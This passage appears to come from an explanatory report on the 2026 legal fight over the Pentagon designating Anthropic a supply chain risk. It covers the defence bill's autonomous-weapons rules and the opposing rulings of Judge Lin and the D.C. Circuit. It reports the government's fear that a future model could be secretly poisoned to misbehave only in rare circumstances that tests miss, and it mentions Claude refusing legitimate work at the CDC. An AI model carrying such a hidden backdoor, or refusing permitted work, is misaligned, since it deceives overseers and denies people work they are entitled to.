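But the rule is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's agreement. OpenAI said in February that it kept "full discretion" over its safeguards and could update its classifiers. If one of those classifiers can block a military request, OpenAI arguably has more of the power that Trump told agencies to eliminate than Anthropic had. The Pentagon may have resolved this by requiring approval for changes, or by treating agreed safeguards as part of the system it bought. The memorandum does not mention OpenAI.

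Trump also prohibited "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", which does not address Amodei's complaint about lawful surveillance. He gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the policy on which OpenAI's weapons clause partly relies. As Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold note in *The NDAA* (2026), an earlier defence act requires the Pentagon to brief Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive. The Pentagon does not need Congress's consent to make the change.

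### The defence bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence authorisation bill, finished on 10 June, would take away some of that discretion by setting rules on autonomous weapons and military AI. Two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, wrote much of the text, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and stop it, and the military would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The bill would also bar AI from making the decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

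The committee's measure falls short of Anthropic's limit. It keeps the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a weapon that chose its own targets might still meet. Its main effect would be to stop the Pentagon from weakening that standard by itself. The committee also largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

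On surveillance, the committee came closer to what Anthropic wanted. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the bill would ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. The Arms Control Association found these protections less specific than those in other Democratic senators' proposals. The ban's reach would depend largely on what the Pentagon's lawyers counted as monitoring.

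One of the separate bills came from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat. The Office of Senator Schiff's *HALO Act Text* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "identify, select, or engage targets" without further human involvement. Because of the word "or", this could include a drone that loses contact with its operator and then strikes a tank the operator had already chosen. Amodei's definition would exclude that drone because a human selected the target.

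The House's lighter version would give the Pentagon a year to update its weapons policy and require it to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending an autonomous system's use of force. The provisions that Basumallik and colleagues describe in the two bills cover how the military buys and uses AI, but not when the Pentagon may designate an American supplier as a risk.

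The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. The Senate voted 50 to 46 to take up its own bill, short of the 60 votes needed. In September POGO, a group that monitors government spending and conduct, expected the two chambers to start negotiating a final text, possibly using the Senate committee's draft without a vote by the full Senate. In mid-November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still cited the defence authorisation bill by its Senate number, so the AI rules were probably still proposals in early December.

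## Whether Anthropic was a security risk: what two courts decided

Hegseth excluded Anthropic as a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each exclusion in a different court. One law was Section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Hickey (2026) explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a company excluded under Section 4713 has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic challenged the other designation, under Section 3252, in an ordinary federal trial court in California, along with the February posts by Trump and Hegseth. It filed both cases on 9 March.

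### "Adversary" and "any person"

Congress passed Section 3252 in 2010 because it feared that a globalised technology industry left military systems open to attack. The law covers the risk that an "adversary" might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system to spy on it or degrade it. In 2012 the Pentagon's instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

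Section 4713 is broader. According to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit held that the law applies when "any person" could "manipulate" a product's design or operation and thereby "deny" its function. Section 4713 also mentions sabotage and malicious functions, but it does not require an adversary, and it uses "manipulate" where the older law uses "subvert". Manipulating something, unlike subverting it, can be done without hostility, as when a mechanic manipulates an engine.

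### Michael's four pages

The government's reasons came almost entirely from the memorandum that Michael finished on 2 March. He most feared that Anthropic might disable Claude, or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", if the company thought the military had crossed a red line. He also warned of "drift", in which the model could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. He called Claude a "black box" and thought it might hide biases or backdoors, because nobody can fully predict a large model's behaviour by inspecting it.

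The rest of the memorandum was about Anthropic's conduct. Michael wrote that the company had "opted to publicly spat with DoW" and had used the talks for its own public relations. He also cited its contract terms, the approval role he said it wanted, and the question about the Venezuela raid. In his view, all this had turned a "potentially manageable" negotiation into a security threat.

### What Anthropic can do to a model in use

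Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, gave the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California a detailed account of how Claude reaches the military, and the government did not rebut it. Anthropic trains a model and gives it to the Pentagon or a prime contractor. The Pentagon and the cloud provider then test it with prompts that resemble real tasks. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests. Once the model is in use, it does not change, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. Anthropic also cannot patch it like ordinary software, so it has to train a replacement, which goes through the same tests.

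If that is how it works, Anthropic could not have switched Claude off during an operation, and a deployed model could not drift as Michael described. On 17 March he declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation, but a week later he discussed only the risk from updates. The government's lawyers eventually said that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern", and that the danger was a future version that Anthropic had secretly poisoned.

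This was a better argument, because testers can only try the situations they think of, and a model trained to misbehave in rare circumstances might pass. But the government offered no evidence that its tests were inadequate, and it did not claim that its audit of Anthropic's existing technology had found any tampering. Any AI supplier could poison a model, and the government had conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than other black-box models. Its case against Anthropic in particular therefore depended on whether the company could be trusted.

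The government repeatedly cited the commercial Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as a reason it had lost that trust. The refusals do show that a model's training can interfere with legitimate government work, but Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem once it found out.

The government's dealings over Mythos, a cybersecurity model, are harder to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. On 17 April Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on it. News reports around that time said that the White House budget office was preparing agencies to use Mythos and that NASA and the National Security Agency were deploying it. The government gave the California court no evidence to explain this. It might have argued that finding software flaws is less dangerous than helping to choose targets, though the National Security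 Agency is not a low-risk customer.

### Judge Lin: punishment for speaking out

On 26 March Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. It blocked Trump's directive to federal agencies, Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic, and the Section 3252 designation. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully switching suppliers. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

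Lin's 59-page judgment of 27 August went further, finding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Anthropic first had to show that its public criticism was a substantial motive for the government's actions. Lin had unusually direct evidence of this, because Hegseth had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and Michael had listed its behaviour in the press among his reasons. The government then had to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin was not persuaded, because the two limits had been in place throughout the relationship and she found no mention of a supply chain risk until the argument had become public.

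This seems the most contestable part of her judgment. Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February made the designation depend on whether Anthropic accepted a contract term. He did not ask the company to stop talking to reporters, and if Amodei had signed, the designation would probably not have followed. Lin replied that, by the government's own account, its fear of a secretly altered model would have remained "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". That shows an inconsistency in the government lawyers' argument, but it is weaker evidence of what Hegseth would have done in February. Her finding is more convincing for the broader measures, because a disagreement over military contract terms does not explain why Trump banned Claude from agencies with no military role.

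Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process. The government normally has to give a company notice and a chance to respond before labeling it a security risk and taking away its right to compete for federal work. Anthropic saw the basis for the designation only after it sued. Lin thought an earlier hearing could have mattered, because the company could readily have corrected Michael's misunderstanding of the technology. She saw no emergency that justified skipping the hearing, since the Pentagon itself decides when to deploy a new model.

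On the statute, Lin held that Section 3252 is aimed at covert acts and hacks, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Lin also held that being stubborn or asking awkward questions does not make a supplier an adversary. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. The law required him to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but his six identical letters discussed none. The Pentagon's rules call for a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one while he was negotiating the contract. He finished it one business day after Hegseth had announced the result.

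The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings between military contractors and Anthropic. But Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also left the Pentagon free to choose any AI supplier and to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

### The D.C. Circuit: what Anthropic does, not why

Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao handled the Section 4713 case. On 8 April they declined to suspend the designation while the case was pending, but they sped up the schedule. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtained vital technology "during an active military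 conflict". In their order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), they already attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal.

The technology's opacity came up again at oral argument on 19 May. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 3 June the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation. Anthropic then filed a second petition to protect its challenge, according to Foretek's *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026). The court joined that petition to the first.

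The D.C. Circuit denied both petitions on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas wrote the opinion and Rao joined it. Bot Mutiny quotes his central point about risk, that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He did not doubt the company's "noble intentions". But Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and he held that it could manipulate the product this way without any bad motive.

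Katsas also addressed Anthropic's evidence that it has no kill switch. He wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", so it would keep needing new versions, all trained by Anthropic. This is a much better response to the technical evidence than Michael's memorandum. The Pentagon can test a new version and reject it, as Lin had pointed out, but it would then have to keep using an ageing model while other militaries adopt newer ones.

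The difficulty with Katsas's reading is that it seems to make the definition wide enough to include every AI company. They all train their own models, and OpenAI also keeps control over its safeguards. Anthropic stands out mainly because it refused the Pentagon's terms.

Katsas accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but he found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. He concluded that the Pentagon had acted because of the company's "refusal to assent to a contract term that the Department deemed essential".

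Anthropic also complained that the Pentagon had claimed urgency to avoid giving advance notice. Katsas held that any error was harmless. The Pentagon had sent its supporting materials on 19 March, Anthropic had responded, and Hegseth had declined to change his mind on 3 June, so Katsas concluded that Anthropic could not show that an earlier challenge would have helped. This is reasonable if Hegseth was as open to persuasion afterwards as he would have been before the decision. That is doubtful, because he had told the public in February that his decision was final. Katsas also rejected the constitutional due process claim, holding that the need to move quickly allowed the Pentagon to act first and hear Anthropic afterwards.

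Katsas also said that the Pentagon did not have to look for a narrower remedy. Hegseth could make "a clean break," he said, and avoid the delay and expense of examining every possible use of Claude by every prime contractor. Throughout, Katsas left the weighing of risks from a new technology largely to the secretary. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes his conclusion that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the statute or the Constitution.

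### Henderson's dissent

Henderson thought Anthropic did not meet even the broader definition. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it means intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, the law was not meant for "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also worried that any company replacing Anthropic would have to "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

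Judges often interpret a general word at the end of a list by the specific words before it. But Congress had the 2010 law as a model and chose a different verb, which Katsas could reasonably take as deliberate. Henderson's reading still leaves the newer law broader than the old one, because "any person" could include people who are not foreign adversaries, such as a criminal or a disgruntled employee. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, sided against the majority, criticising it for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

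### How both rulings can stand

The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in Section 3252. In early September, the government had already told the court that the two designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). A company can be a risk under one definition but not the other, and neither court can overrule the other.

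The different wording does not fully explain why the rulings differ. Lin found that Hegseth acted to punish speech and faced no emergency, while Katsas found that he acted because of a contract term and needed to move quickly. Lin was also judging the February posts and their sweeping bans, which may account for part of the difference, but the two courts still disagree about why Hegseth acted in the first days of March.

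The label still in force stops contractors from using Claude on defence contracts, MeriTalk reported. They can use it for other work, because a court in California blocked Hegseth's attempt to ban all business with Anthropic. An aerospace company, for example, cannot use Claude to write software for a missile it is building for the Pentagon, but it can use Claude on its airliners. Civilian agencies may use Claude again but are not required to.

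Some of the damage came before any judge ruled. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the government's actions. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that if every measure took full effect, it would lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and its total 2026 revenue would fall by several billion dollars. Its losses should be smaller now that only one designation remains. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing, but Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was in force at the time.

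Trade associations told Lin that their members had "no clear guidance" on what to do if the products they sold already included Anthropic's technology. The Industry Trade Associations (2026) also supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

### The objection to the appeals ruling

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September decision widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. The concern is understandable, because many software companies update their products and restrict how customers use them. If a company can be deemed a supply chain risk without bad motive or concealment, a supplier that turns down a contract term cannot easily tell whether it will lose one sale or all its defence work, including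 work for other contractors.

The best answer is that if a supplier's honest design choice causes a system to fail in combat, the soldiers relying on it are no safer than if a saboteur had done it. If the law required malice, the secretary would have to wait for proof of motive that he may never get. Cancelling Anthropic's contract would also have left Claude inside other companies' products, which was the government's reason for wanting more than its ordinary purchasing powers. The designation doesn't stop Anthropic from selling to the rest of the economy, and the secretary still has to justify it to a court.

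This is a good argument for letting the Pentagon remove a product it cannot depend on, but a weaker one for such a loose definition. Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with companies the government has formally barred, and those rules normally give a company a chance to respond before barring it. The promised court review also protects companies less if judges accept a hearing held after the decision and do not require the Pentagon to examine narrower options in any detail.

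### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic petitioned the three judges or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Supreme Court precedent and with Lin's judgment.

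Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse thought one likely here because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the petition had been reported by early December. In California, the government's paused appeal covers only the March injunction, so the government would have to challenge the August judgment separately.
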